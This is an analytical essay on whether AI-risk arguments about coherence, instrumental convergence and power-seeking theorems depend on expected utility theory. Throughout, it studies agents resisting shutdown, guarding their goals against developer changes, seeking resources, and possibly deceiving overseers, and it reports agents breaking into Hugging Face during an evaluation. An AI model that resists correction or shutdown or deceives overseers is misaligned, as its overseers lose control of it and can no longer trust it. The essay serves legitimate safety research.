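Yudkowsky replied that an exploiter can swap incomparable goods in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. He added that money pumps for completeness and transitivity, combined with Wald's theorem, imply premise 1. Thornley answered that the rule blocks those swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future and avoids dominated strategies without being an expected utility maximizer. A rock also avoids dominated strategies, but only because it has no preferences.

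Thornley's counterexample was an arbitrarily powerful agent with these preferences over A, A⁻ and B. It is enough to refute a claimed theorem, but it is little evidence about which agents developers are likely to build. Thornley accepted that attempts to build the most powerful agent possible might well produce something close to an expected utility maximizer. He mainly wanted to reject the claim that a powerful agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer would later become one because of these arguments.

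Incompleteness also matters less within a single decision problem than across many. If the agent swaps A for B and then keeps B, its behaviour fits a complete ordering with B at the top. The incompleteness shows only if the agent sometimes keeps A when it faces the same offers again. So an argument that needs only a ranking of the policies in one problem can often treat the agent's preferences as if they were complete.

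### The twitching robot

Even if premise 1 were true, premise 4 would not follow. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) describes a robot that does nothing but twitch. Its policy specifies how it moves after every possible history. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the robot follows this policy exactly and 0 to every other history. The robot maximizes this function, and there is no obvious way to exploit it. The same construction works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with A.

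Whether the twitching robot has a reason to look after itself depends on the details of its utility function. Shah gives the robot a point for each step at which it acts as its policy specifies. An author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out in the comments that the points have to stop as soon as the robot departs from its policy. Otherwise, if oil would make it last longer, the robot could skip one twitch to fetch some and earn more points later. If the points do stop, the robot has no reason to look after itself unless its policy includes doing so.

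This construction doesn't use the independence axiom. If the robot knows what each action leads to, every policy produces a single history, so there are no lotteries for independence to constrain. A complete ordering over finitely many histories is enough to give an ordinal utility function.

Adding chance doesn't change the result. As long as the robot follows its twitching policy, its history has utility 1 however any coin tosses land. The policy's expected utility, risk-weighted utility and maximin value are therefore all 1, so all three rules rank it at the top.

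Shah later turned this into a challenge, arguing that if the case for AI risk is sound, it should also hold in a universe without chance where the AI can predict everything. Most of the axioms have no effect in that universe, and the rest require little more than a transitive ranking, which hardly seems enough to show that AI is dangerous.

Yudkowsky's essay assumes a goal instead of deriving one from unexploitability. In one of its main examples, a hospital administrator named Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert pays $600,000 to save one life and refuses to pay $400,000 to save another, moving the money would save more lives for the same budget. His choices must therefore fit some consistent price per life, at least if the individual options are small compared with the budget. This result holds without any probabilities, but Yudkowsky says that logic alone can't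 show that Robert wants to save lives.

Ronny Fernandez tried to recover a link between utility and goals in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). Fernandez agreed that every object maximizes some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to whatever the object actually causes. But Fernandez argued that if modelling something as an expected utility maximizer is a good idea, then its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling it.

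This is plausible, and it explains what is wrong with the twitching robot's utility function. Nobody can write the function down without first knowing the whole policy, so it predicts nothing new. By contrast, a short description of a chess program's goal, "it wants to win", lets us predict a great many of its moves. That description would remain useful even if the program weighed its chances of winning, drawing and losing by a risk-weighted formula.

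### Preferences about the future

The twitching robot is harmless because its preferences are about its own movements. In December 2024 the LessWrong essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* asked whether every sufficiently smart mind would come to resemble a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent. In the comments, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that the discussion would be clearer if people replaced "act somewhat like VNM-agents" with "care about what will happen in the future".

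Preferences about histories can include preferences about the future. For example, someone may want a forest to survive and also want to keep a promise. A snapshot of the world at the end may not show whether they kept the promise. Shah notes that utility functions over snapshots leave out some things that matter, while utility functions over complete histories are flexible enough to fit any behaviour. A later section returns to this distinction in connection with Alexander Turner's theorems about power.

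We can also test the coherence argument in reverse, by keeping preferences about the future and dropping the assumption of independence. Suppose an agent cares only that a cathedral is standing in 2100. If it respects stochastic dominance, it always prefers a higher chance that the cathedral stands, so it will look for ways to raise that chance. With only two outcomes, stochastic dominance already implies independence, because mixing the same lottery into two options never changes which of them gives the cathedral the better chance.

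The independence axiom starts to matter when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose the cathedral can end up ruined, damaged or intact, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. One plan leaves it damaged for certain, and another has a 60% chance of leaving it intact and a 40% chance of ruining it. An expected utility maximizer values the second plan at 1.2 and prefers it. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² values the second plan at 0.72 and prefers certain damage. But if either agent can add a 10% chance of a full repair to its chosen plan without changing anything else, it will. The two agents take different risks in pursuit of the same goal, and both are goal-directed in the sense that matters for AI risk.

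The argument here depends more on stochastic dominance than on the complete ordering. An agent that scores lotteries by mean utility minus standard deviation has a complete ordering and may care only about the future, yet it would choose certain ruin for the cathedral over a 40% chance that it stands. A maximin agent fails more mildly, since it reliably protects the cathedral only if it can make the cathedral completely safe.

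The 2024 essay offers economies as a possible real example of powerful optimization without independence, an idea it credits to Garrabrant. Suppose farmers who fear a drought spend their savings on reservoirs. If the drought never comes, they have less money than if nobody had expected one, so the economy does less of what they want. The chance of a drought has changed what the economy "prefers" when no drought comes. Economies nevertheless get better at producing things over time.

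The essay calls this only a "maybe-example" because its author knows of no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves or invaders. The author also knows of no such account of how an expected utility maximizer would stop parts of its own processor from acquiring new goals. Like Alice and Bob, an economy may also fail the dominance test if outcomes are described coarsely, so it is a less clear-cut case than the risk-weighted agent.

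Byrnes gave a separate reason to expect agents that care about the distant future. Other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will affect it more than agents that also care about, say, keeping humans in control. The essay's author replied that the single-minded agents might achieve this by creating agents with other interests. For example, a mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might do better with assistants who love mathematics in general and need little supervision. Neither argument relies on independence.

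### Grace's argument from pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that coherence is still relevant, because it depends on an agent's internal preferences as well as its behaviour. For example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second car is more likely to drive off once the couple inside agrees.

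Grace's example closest to AI is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. Some strange utility function would justify this, but an assistant that wants its user to have a good membership and more money has a reason to change. In Grace's account, the agent may reform itself, designers or selection processes may reform it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it.

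Grace expects reform to make agents more goal-directed, because a reformed agent will probably resemble its former self but waste less. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting to ride dolphins. It is even less likely to end up wanting to perform an exact sequence of twitches. This seems right, but the pressure to reform is much stronger for some requirements than for others.

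| Requirement | What a violation can cost | How the agent can stop the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No preference cycles | Paying to go round in circles | Break the cycle |
| Stochastic dominance | Worse chances in a single choice | Obey it |
| Independence | Paying to undo or prevent its own later choices | Obey it, or commit to whole policies |
| Completeness | Drifting to something worse by way of an option it can't compare | Obey it, or follow Thornley's rule |
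| Continuity | No guaranteed loss | Nothing to fix |

The range of 10 to 15 blue balls looks more like a preferential gap than indifference, because a slightly better price within that range doesn't create a preference. An agent could keep the gap and use Thornley's rule to avoid bad trades, just as an agent that violates independence could become resolute. Grace doesn't claim that the pressure is irresistible, and notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

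The pressure toward coherence also gives an agent no reason to change preferences that are odd but consistent, such as valuing a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. Its owner may still object, since someone who won't pay $13 for a red ball has a reason to retrain an assistant that pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that a system with no relevant preferences may face no pressure toward coherence. Shah similarly replied to Grace that the argument works if we assume an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumes goal-directedness from the start.

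### The argument moves to training

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a 2026 comment on Shah's essay, arguing that if training grades an AI on later outcomes, it will penalize strategies that run in circles. Training will therefore also eliminate any preference for circular histories, even though such a preference is logically possible. His example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. He thought the agents could not have done this if they had been pursuing arbitrary preferences about their own histories.

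Another participant replied that the case for danger first argues that the AI will care about outcomes, and then argues about what a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will do. Shah's point was that the first part needs support from outside the theorems, and Yudkowsky's remarks about training provide some. The participant compared this to a classroom stock market run by teenagers who want the prices to spell out funny numbers and don't care how much play money they end up with. They would pass up easy profits, so a theorem about traders who want money wouldn't describe them. Someone else objected that these teenagers would soon run out of play money, leaving the traders who want money to set the prices.

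An essay posted to LessWrong in May 2026 supports Shah's view with an example of a machine more useful than a twitching robot. It compares an AI trader that cares only about profit with a second trader whose utility function rewards copying the first one's trade when that trade is legal and making no trade when it isn't. The second trader is also an expected utility maximizer, and it performs just as well whenever the best trade is legal. But its preferences are about its actions, so it doesn't break the law to make money.

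The essay concedes that preferences about outcomes are often easier to train. A trading firm knows its profit every day, whereas courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. It roughly estimates that training a profit-seeker and then a law-abiding imitator would take two runs instead of one. Doubling the cost of a very large project is a serious obstacle but not an insurmountable one. The harder problem is that somebody has to judge which actions are acceptable, and a very capable system might deceive its overseers in ways they can't detect.

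## Are survival, resources and information still useful without independence?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. For example, a program whose only goal is to win at chess and one whose only goal is to prove theorems could both use faster hardware, and neither can pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, represent their goals as utility functions, protect those functions from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them.

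*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) has a similar list: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Bostrom argues that each would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Bostrom states his thesis in terms of chances, not expected utility. If an agent can only achieve a goal or fail, a higher chance of success is better by stochastic dominance, and with two outcomes dominance already implies independence. The axiom can therefore make a difference only for goals that an agent can achieve to three or more degrees, such as making money or winning many games of chess. In the Allais examples below, outcomes are again final sums of money.

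### More resources, more options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents a decision problem by the set of lotteries the agent could reach by following some policy. Extra resources usually enlarge this set, because the agent can still carry out its old plans and some new ones too. Suppose the set grows from S to S′, and the agent is a resolute chooser with a complete ordering over lotteries and finitely many policies.

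1. The best lottery in S is also in S′.
2. So the best lottery in S′ is at least as good as the best lottery in S.

A resolute chooser gets the lottery it ranks highest in the set available to it, so adding lotteries to the set never makes it worse off by its own ranking. This argument doesn't use independence, continuity or even stochastic dominance. It applies to the risk-weighted agent, to a maximin agent, and to an agent that scores lotteries by mean utility minus standard deviation. Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption", but this part of the case for instrumental convergence doesn't need that assumption.

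The first step requires that the old lotteries are still available. They may not be if unused resources cost something to keep, as a warehouse does when it needs guards. Other people may also react to the extra resources. A country that builds missiles may provoke an attack even if it never intends to fire them. The agent must also not dislike power itself, or every outcome in which it holds the extra resources would be a little worse than before.

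Whether the old lotteries are still available also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. On the defence of the Allais choices discussed earlier, getting nothing after turning down a million is worse than just getting nothing. If the worse outcome has a utility of −10 and the others keep their usual utilities of 0, 1 and 2, L2 has an expected utility of 1.09 when it is the only lottery on offer. When the agent can also choose L1, the expected utility of L2 falls to 0.99, so the agent takes L1 and gets a utility of 1. This agent would therefore pay to have fewer options, even though it satisfies every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. The resolute risk-weighted agent, which violates independence, wouldn't pay for this as long as its outcomes are only sums of money.

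Never doing worse is also a weaker result than Bostrom's conclusion that agents are likely to pursue resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Robbing the bank replaces the old set of lotteries with lotteries over outcomes that include a robbery, rather than adding to the old set. This limits the argument as much for agents that maximize expected utility as for agents that don't.

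An agent gains from extra resources only if they give it a lottery it strictly prefers to its previous best. They often do, because one of the new lotteries stochastically dominates the old best. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an expected utility maximizer whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps acquiring resources to check its count, because each check makes success slightly more likely and it has no better use for the resources.

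The paperclip example doesn't depend on expected utility maximization. Suppose one more check raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. An expected utility maximizer that assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure gains 0.0009 from the check. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² gains about 0.0018, twice as much, because its rule gives extra weight to increases in probability near certainty. A maximin agent would place no value on the check unless it made success certain.

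### Staying switched on

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument for self-preservation to the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. If the robot is off, it plays no chess, so it should try to stay on. This argument doesn't mention expected utility or depend on it, because if shutdown guarantees the worst possible outcome, staying on stochastically dominates shutting down as long as there is some chance of a game.

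Shutdown isn't always the worst outcome, since a robot that stays on might lose credit for games it has already won, or do damage. In those cases the more-options argument applies instead. A robot that is on can usually get the same result as being off by sitting still, and it can also do other things. But sitting still doesn't always have the same effect as shutdown. If the owner would replace the robot with a better chess player, shutdown could lead to more good chess than the robot could arrange by itself.

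Bostrom points out that a software agent, which can copy itself and move between machines, may not care whether any particular copy survives, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. Self-preservation also depends on the agent having a goal that extends into the future.

A complete ordering isn't enough to make an agent want to survive. Suppose that playing on gives the robot a 1% chance of a result worth 1 and otherwise 0, while being off guarantees 0. The agent that subtracts the standard deviation from the expected value gives playing on a score of about −0.09, so it would rather be off. If it can stay on and do nothing, staying on is no worse than being shut down, as the more-options argument requires, but the agent still has no reason to resist shutdown.

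### When extra options do harm

A sophisticated chooser may fail to get the best lottery in its set, because it can't count on its later self to carry out the best policy. In the Allais tree, the option of swapping the million for the gamble lowers the value of the risk-weighted agent's position from 1 to 0.9901, so the agent would give up as much as 0.0099 in value to have the option removed. A sure million is still in the set, because some policy leads to it, but this agent won't follow that policy.

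An option can harm the agent only if it stays open while the agent's situation changes, as it does here when the draw removes the other 89% of cases. If the agent must accept or refuse an option immediately, it can compare where each choice leads and take the better one.

Even then, the agent loses nothing if it can discard the option without penalty before the draw. Keeping the option is worth 0.9901 and discarding it is worth 1, so the agent discards it. A resolute agent therefore needs to be able to leave a resource unused, while a sophisticated agent may need to put the resource out of its own reach, as people do when they lock their savings in a pension. Money and computing time are fairly easy to give up in this way, but skills are harder.

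More money can also help the agent pay for a lock. The case for acquiring resources therefore mostly holds for sophisticated agents that violate independence, though they will sometimes refuse a resource they can't discard. They might also prefer to be off during a particular draw, because staying on keeps later choices open. This matters for the arguments about shutdown in a later section.

### Free information

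Information falls under cognitive enhancement on Bostrom's list. The main result about its value is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good proved that a coherent agent in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

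The proof compares choosing after learning which piece of evidence e is true with choosing now. Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of option a given e. Then

Σ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) · EU(a | e) = maxₐ EU(a).

The left side is the value of learning first and then picking the best option. The middle is the value of picking one option and sticking to it whatever the evidence. The left side can't be smaller than the middle, since an agent that learns first could still pick the same option every time. The equality on the right depends on expected utility, because an option's value before learning is the average of its values afterwards under expected utility but not under risk-weighted utility.

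Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and notes that the proof presupposes that gathering the evidence doesn't affect anything the success of the options depends on. Bostrom notes that formal models of information also assume that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't observe its internal state. For example, a seller who can tell that a buyer has had a painting appraised may raise the price. These conditions resemble the ones for resources, and they apply to expected utility maximizers too.

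Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved a result in the other direction. If an agent has a complete and transitive ranking but violates independence, it will decline free information in some situation. Suppose it prefers B to A but prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C. It has to choose between the two mixtures, and it can first learn whether the event with probability p has happened. If it learns the event has happened, it will choose B, so learning leads to pB + (1−p)C. Without the information, it will choose pA + (1−p)C, which it prefers, so it turns the information down.

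The Allais choice between L1 and L2 has this structure. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) presents it as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. L1 pays $1 million on every ticket. L2 pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2–11 and $1 million on the rest. (The paper uses smaller prizes, but this changes nothing important.) The agent holds one ticket and can learn something about its number before choosing.

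| What the agent learns before choosing | Sophisticated, risk-weighted | Resolute, risk-weighted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Whether the ticket is one of 1–11 | 0.9901 | 1 | 1.09 |
| The exact number | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 |

Learning whether the ticket is one of 1–11 leaves the sophisticated agent worse off by 0.0099, the same amount as the unwanted option in the previous example. The losses are equal because both the information and the option let the agent make its choice in the 11% branch without regard to the rest of the lottery.

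Campbell-Moore and Salow add that anyone who makes both of Allais's choices must want to avoid this information in one of them. If the ticket is one of 1–11, the choice between L1 and L2 is the same as the choice between L3 and L4, so the information will reverse one of the two preferences. For the p² agent, it reverses the preference for L1. It does no harm in the choice between L3 and L4, because the agent would gamble with or without it.

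In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) explains the aversion to information by the risk of misleading evidence. True evidence is misleading here if it leads the agent to a choice that turns out worse than the one it would have made without it. An agent that learns that its ticket is one of 1–11 will switch to L2. On ticket 1, which has a 1% chance, it loses the $1 million it would have had. On tickets 2–11, which have a 10% chance, it gets $5 million instead of $1 million. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities weighs a gain of 0.10 against a loss of 0.01. With r(p) = p², the gain counts for only 0.01 and the loss for 0.0199, so the agent is worse off by 0.0099.

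Wakker regarded this as a reason to accept independence, and Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, called it an "ingenious defense" of the axiom. But for this agent, choosing between ignorance and knowledge is the same as choosing between L1 and L2. People who think it reasonable to prefer L1 therefore have no obvious reason to be embarrassed by preferring ignorance, and anyone who finds that absurd has probably already rejected the preference for L1. Wakker concedes that the argument may look circular and suggests reading it partly as a proposal about how decision theory should set up its basic concepts.

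### How much information can hurt

Complete information is safe for a much wider class of agents. Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, showed that free information that removes all the relevant uncertainty never makes an agent worse off if the agent chooses only by what is still possible and satisfies a weak form of dominance. This form of dominance requires that replacing some prizes with better ones, without changing their probabilities, never makes a lottery worse. An agent that will know the exact result of every option can pick the best one in each case, and by dominance the resulting lottery is at least as good as committing to a single option now. In the last row of the table, even the sophisticated agent gains 0.01.

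Without dominance, an agent can prefer to avoid even complete information. Suppose the agent that subtracts the standard deviation from the expected value is offered a bet with a 1% chance of gaining 1 and a 99% chance of losing 1. Without knowing the result, it refuses and gets 0. If it could see the result first, it would take the bet only when it was going to win. Before looking, it would then have a 1% chance of getting 1 and a 99% chance of getting 0, which it scores at −0.09, so a sophisticated agent with this rule would prefer not to look.

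Schlee's result is only partly reassuring about real agents, because nearly all the evidence they gather is incomplete. A medical test, for example, changes the probability of an illness without settling how the treatment will go. But incomplete evidence doesn't usually hurt the risk-weighted agent either. It does so only when the agent would respond by changing its choice in a way it disapproves of beforehand. If an unrelated coin toss worth half a unit of utility is still to come, as in an earlier section, the p² agent already prefers L2, so learning whether its ticket is one of 1–11 does it no harm.

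A resolute agent never needs to avoid information. Information gives the agent new policies, since it can now act differently depending on what it learns, and removes none, since it can still ignore what it learns. The value of information is therefore a special case of the more-options argument. Schlee notes that Mark Machina had answered Wakker in much the same way. Campbell-Moore and Salow agree that resolute choice makes free information harmless, though they say it does so "somewhat trivially". The agent in the middle row of the table avoids harm only by taking the million regardless of what it has learned.

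Bostrom's other instrumental goals are mostly combinations of survival, resources and information. Better technology gives an agent new ways to turn the same materials into things it wants, so the argument for resources also applies to technology. Cognitive enhancement helps an agent find good policies among those it already has, and it also supplies information. A sophisticated agent that violates independence would normally want to plan better, but it might reject a particular improvement in forecasting if the forecasts would tempt it away from its plan.

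### Keeping one's goals

Of the items on the two lists, goal preservation changes most without independence. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The paper also describes exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment for adopting a marketer's goals. Gallow asks whether agents with randomly picked goals would also want to preserve them, which a later section discusses.

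For an expected utility maximizer acting alone, the ideal successor has the same preferences and at least as much ability. The option the successor ranks highest at a later decision point is also part of the builder's best overall plan, so the builder has nothing to correct. The main exceptions involve other agents. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits Carl Shulman with the example of a system that gives itself a desire for retribution and lets its rivals see this, which deters them from attacking. Bostrom describes agents that come to value keeping promises so that others will make deals with them.

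A sophisticated agent that violates independence has a reason to make its successor different from itself, even when no one else is involved. In the Allais tree, a successor exactly like the risk-weighted agent will gamble, so the agent would give up as much as 0.0099 to build one that takes the million. The agent is like someone who can't make a credible promise, except that the other party is its own later self.

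The sophisticated agent wants to change how its successor chooses, which it can do without changing how the successor ranks lotteries as a whole. A resolute successor with the same ranking takes the million, so the sophisticated agent has a reason to become resolute if it can rewrite itself without losing anything.

After this rewrite, the agent can stop modifying itself, because any further rewrite would lead to some policy, and a resolute agent already follows the available policy it ranks highest. It would also resist a change imposed from outside. If, before the draw, developers tried to turn it into an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities, it would foresee the gamble and object. Goal preservation then covers the agent's attitude to risk as well as its utilities.

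The agent's later behaviour depends on when it rewrites itself, because it counts only the possibilities that are still open at that moment. It takes the million if it becomes resolute before the draw, but gambles if it waits until the 11% branch has come up. It is also not fully updateless. If Omega asked it for $100 because of a coin that landed before the rewrite, it would refuse, though it would pay if the toss came afterwards.

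The rewrite may also not be worth the trouble. Bales argues that violations of the axioms do an agent little harm if nobody is likely to exploit them, and that leaving them uncorrected saves effort. Bostrom makes the same point about inconsistent beliefs.

### Would it rewrite itself to obey independence?

Omohundro's 2008 talk uses the coherence argument to make a stronger claim, that self-improving AIs will approach the behaviour of a rational economic agent. The argument is that evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, while a self-improving AI can look for every possible weakness in advance and remove them all if that doesn't take too many resources.

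The search for weaknesses could just as well end with a resolute agent, which has no reason of this kind to go further.

It might still end up with an expected utility maximizer as its successor, but one with different utilities. In the Allais tree, a successor that maximizes expected utility will take the million if it values $5 million at less than 1.1 times $1 million. This is more than a quirk of one example. Take any decision problem that the p² agent knows in advance. Let pᵢ be the chance that its favourite policy yields at least the i-th outcome, qᵢ the same chance under some other policy, and dᵢ the gap in utility between the i-th outcome and the one below it. Since (qᵢ − pᵢ)² is never negative,

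qᵢ² − pᵢ² ≥ 2pᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ).

When both sides are multiplied by dᵢ and summed over all the outcomes, the left side becomes the other policy's risk-weighted utility minus the favourite's, which is zero or less. The right side must then be zero or less too. It equals the other policy's expected utility minus the favourite's for an agent whose utility gaps are 2pᵢdᵢ instead of dᵢ. So the favourite policy also maximizes expected utility for a successor with these adjusted utilities, and the builder can safely hand over the whole problem if the successor breaks ties in the right way.

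The adjusted utilities depend on the problem. For the Allais tree, the builder's favourite policy gives a 100% chance of at least $1 million and no chance of $5 million, so the successor should value the two prizes equally. For a direct choice between L3 and L4, the favourite gives a 10% chance of at least $1 million and the same chance of $5 million, so the successor should keep the builder's original utilities, up to scale. A successor built for the first problem would serve the builder badly if something unexpected happened. If it were offered a choice between a sure $1 million and a sure $5 million, it would be indifferent, whereas a resolute successor with the builder's own ordering would take the $5 million.

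So two items on Omohundro's list conflict here. The agent can give up its utility function to approximate expected utility maximization, or it can protect that function and keep violating independence. The result also depends on r. An agent with r(p) = √p may pay a small fee to have a coin toss decide between a sure utility of 1/2 and a quarter chance of 1, rather than take either directly. No expected utility maximizer that dislikes paying the fee would do that, however we adjust its other utilities, because it never values the toss above the better of the two options.

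A better reason to adopt expected utility may be that it makes planning easier. An expected utility maximizer can work out the value of one part of a decision tree without knowing the rest of the tree. The risk-weighted agent can't, because whether it should plan to gamble in the 11% branch depends on what it gets in the other 89% of cases. The philosopher Rachael Briggs raised this objection to Buchak's theory. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that such agents can still simplify their decisions in natural ways, but grants that the theory has real drawbacks.

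For an AI that makes thousands of small decisions within a large plan, the effort of evaluating each one against the whole plan could matter more than the threat of exploitation. Such an AI might apply the full risk-weighted rule to its largest risks, then use the adjusted utilities from that plan, held fixed, for minor decisions. Its everyday choices would look much like those of an expected utility maximizer until a new risk was large enough to change those utilities.

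## Do the power-seeking theorems need expected utility?

The informal case for instrumental convergence is about one agent and what it would gain from an extra option. The power-seeking theorems cover many possible agents and rest on counting how many of their goals favour keeping options open. The best-known ones, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), are about agents that maximize expected reward, but the counting works under much weaker assumptions.

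### Rewards, POWER and orbits

Turner and colleagues model the agent's world as a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives on every visit. A reward that comes t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted reward.

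The POWER of a state measures how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the expected total from s under an optimal policy. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can no longer affect it. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay in its current state or move permanently to one neighbouring state, its current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

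These figures depend on the range of reward functions, and one could choose a range in which every reward function favours shutdown. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by using orbits. The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function that can be made by rearranging its rewards among the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as support the opposite. Ties count for neither side, and "most" can mean exactly half. Every member of an orbit counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with those rewards.

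The main results compare two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after the other, most reward functions favour the action with more options. For agents that maximize their long-run average reward, most reward functions favour avoiding a given shutdown state if the agent could settle somewhere else.

### Shutdown against three outcomes

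Suppose a robot can shut down now, or stay on and later choose one of three other outcomes, with no chance involved. Shutdown comes first in 6 of the 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes. In the other 18, the robot prefers to stay on.

The 24 rankings form a single orbit, since relabelling can turn any of them into any other. The count doesn't use rewards, discounting or probabilities, so the argument requires only a ranking of outcomes and doesn't depend on independence.

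### The same argument for lotteries

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent has to compare lotteries, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough. The counting argument still works for any complete ordering of lotteries.

Let A and B be finite sets of lotteries, such as those the robot can reach by shutting down (A) and by staying on (B). Let φ be a relabelling that swaps some outcomes in pairs and leaves the rest alone, and suppose it carries every lottery in A to a lottery in B. For any complete ordering ≿, define a relabelled ordering ≿′ so that φ(X) ≿′ φ(Y) exactly when X ≿ Y.

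1. Suppose that under ≿ the best lottery in A, called a\*, beats every lottery in B.
2. For any lottery a in A, φ(a) is in B, so a\* ≻ φ(a).
3. Relabelling both sides gives φ(a\*) ≻′ φ(φ(a)), and φ(φ(a)) is just a.
4. So under ≿′, φ(a\*), which is in B, beats every lottery in A.

The relabelling therefore pairs each ordering that favours A with one in the same orbit that favours B. No two orderings share a partner, because applying φ again recovers the original, so at least as many orderings in every orbit favour B as favour A.

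The proof requires each set to have a best lottery, which a complete ordering over a finite set guarantees. It doesn't use independence, continuity or stochastic dominance. If the agent has options outside A and B, the relabelling must also map the full set of options to itself, since otherwise the swap could make a third option the best.

The result gets stronger when B contains several copies of A. Suppose there are n copies, each with its own relabelling that leaves the other copies in place. The i-th relabelling turns an ordering that favours A into one that ranks the i-th copy's best lottery above the other copies' best lotteries. Different relabellings therefore produce different orderings, so at least n orderings favour B for each one that favours A. In the robot example, B contains three copies of shutdown, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

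Relabelling moves utilities between outcomes without changing any probabilities, so relabelling a risk-weighted agent gives another risk-weighted agent with the same function r. The agents counted in the p² agent's case are therefore all p² agents.

The guarantee is the same with or without independence, but the exact count can differ. Suppose shutdown gives a 60% chance of outcome W and otherwise X. If the robot stays on, it can choose a 60% chance of Y and otherwise Z, or a 60% chance of Z and otherwise Y. Swapping W with Y and X with Z turns the shutdown lottery into the first of these two options. Assign utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the outcomes in every possible order. An expected utility maximizer stays on in 14 of the 24 cases and shuts down in 10, while the p² agent splits 12 to 12. Both counts fit the theorem, which guarantees only that the robot doesn't shut down in more than half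 the cases.

### An exception for sophisticated choosers

The proof assumes that the agent gets the lottery it ranks highest. A sophisticated chooser that violates independence sometimes doesn't.

Suppose an agent is due to receive outcome M, but there is a 10% chance that it will later be able to swap M for an equal chance of each of three other outcomes. It can cancel this option in advance for free. Keeping the option makes every lottery available that cancelling does, because the agent can still get M for certain by never swapping. Across all the ways of assigning utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 20 to the four outcomes, the agent's choice depends only on M's utility.

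| Utility of M | Number of assignments | Expected utility | Resolute, risk-weighted | Sophisticated, risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 1 | 6 | Keep | Indifferent | Cancel |
| 2 | 6 | Keep | Indifferent | Cancel |
| 20 | 6 | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |

When M has a utility of 2, the p² agent will value the gamble at about 2.56 and accept it if the chance to swap comes up. Before the draw, it values that plan at only about 1.83, so the sophisticated agent cancels the option. It cancels the option in 12 cases and keeps it in 6, the opposite of what the theorem would predict.

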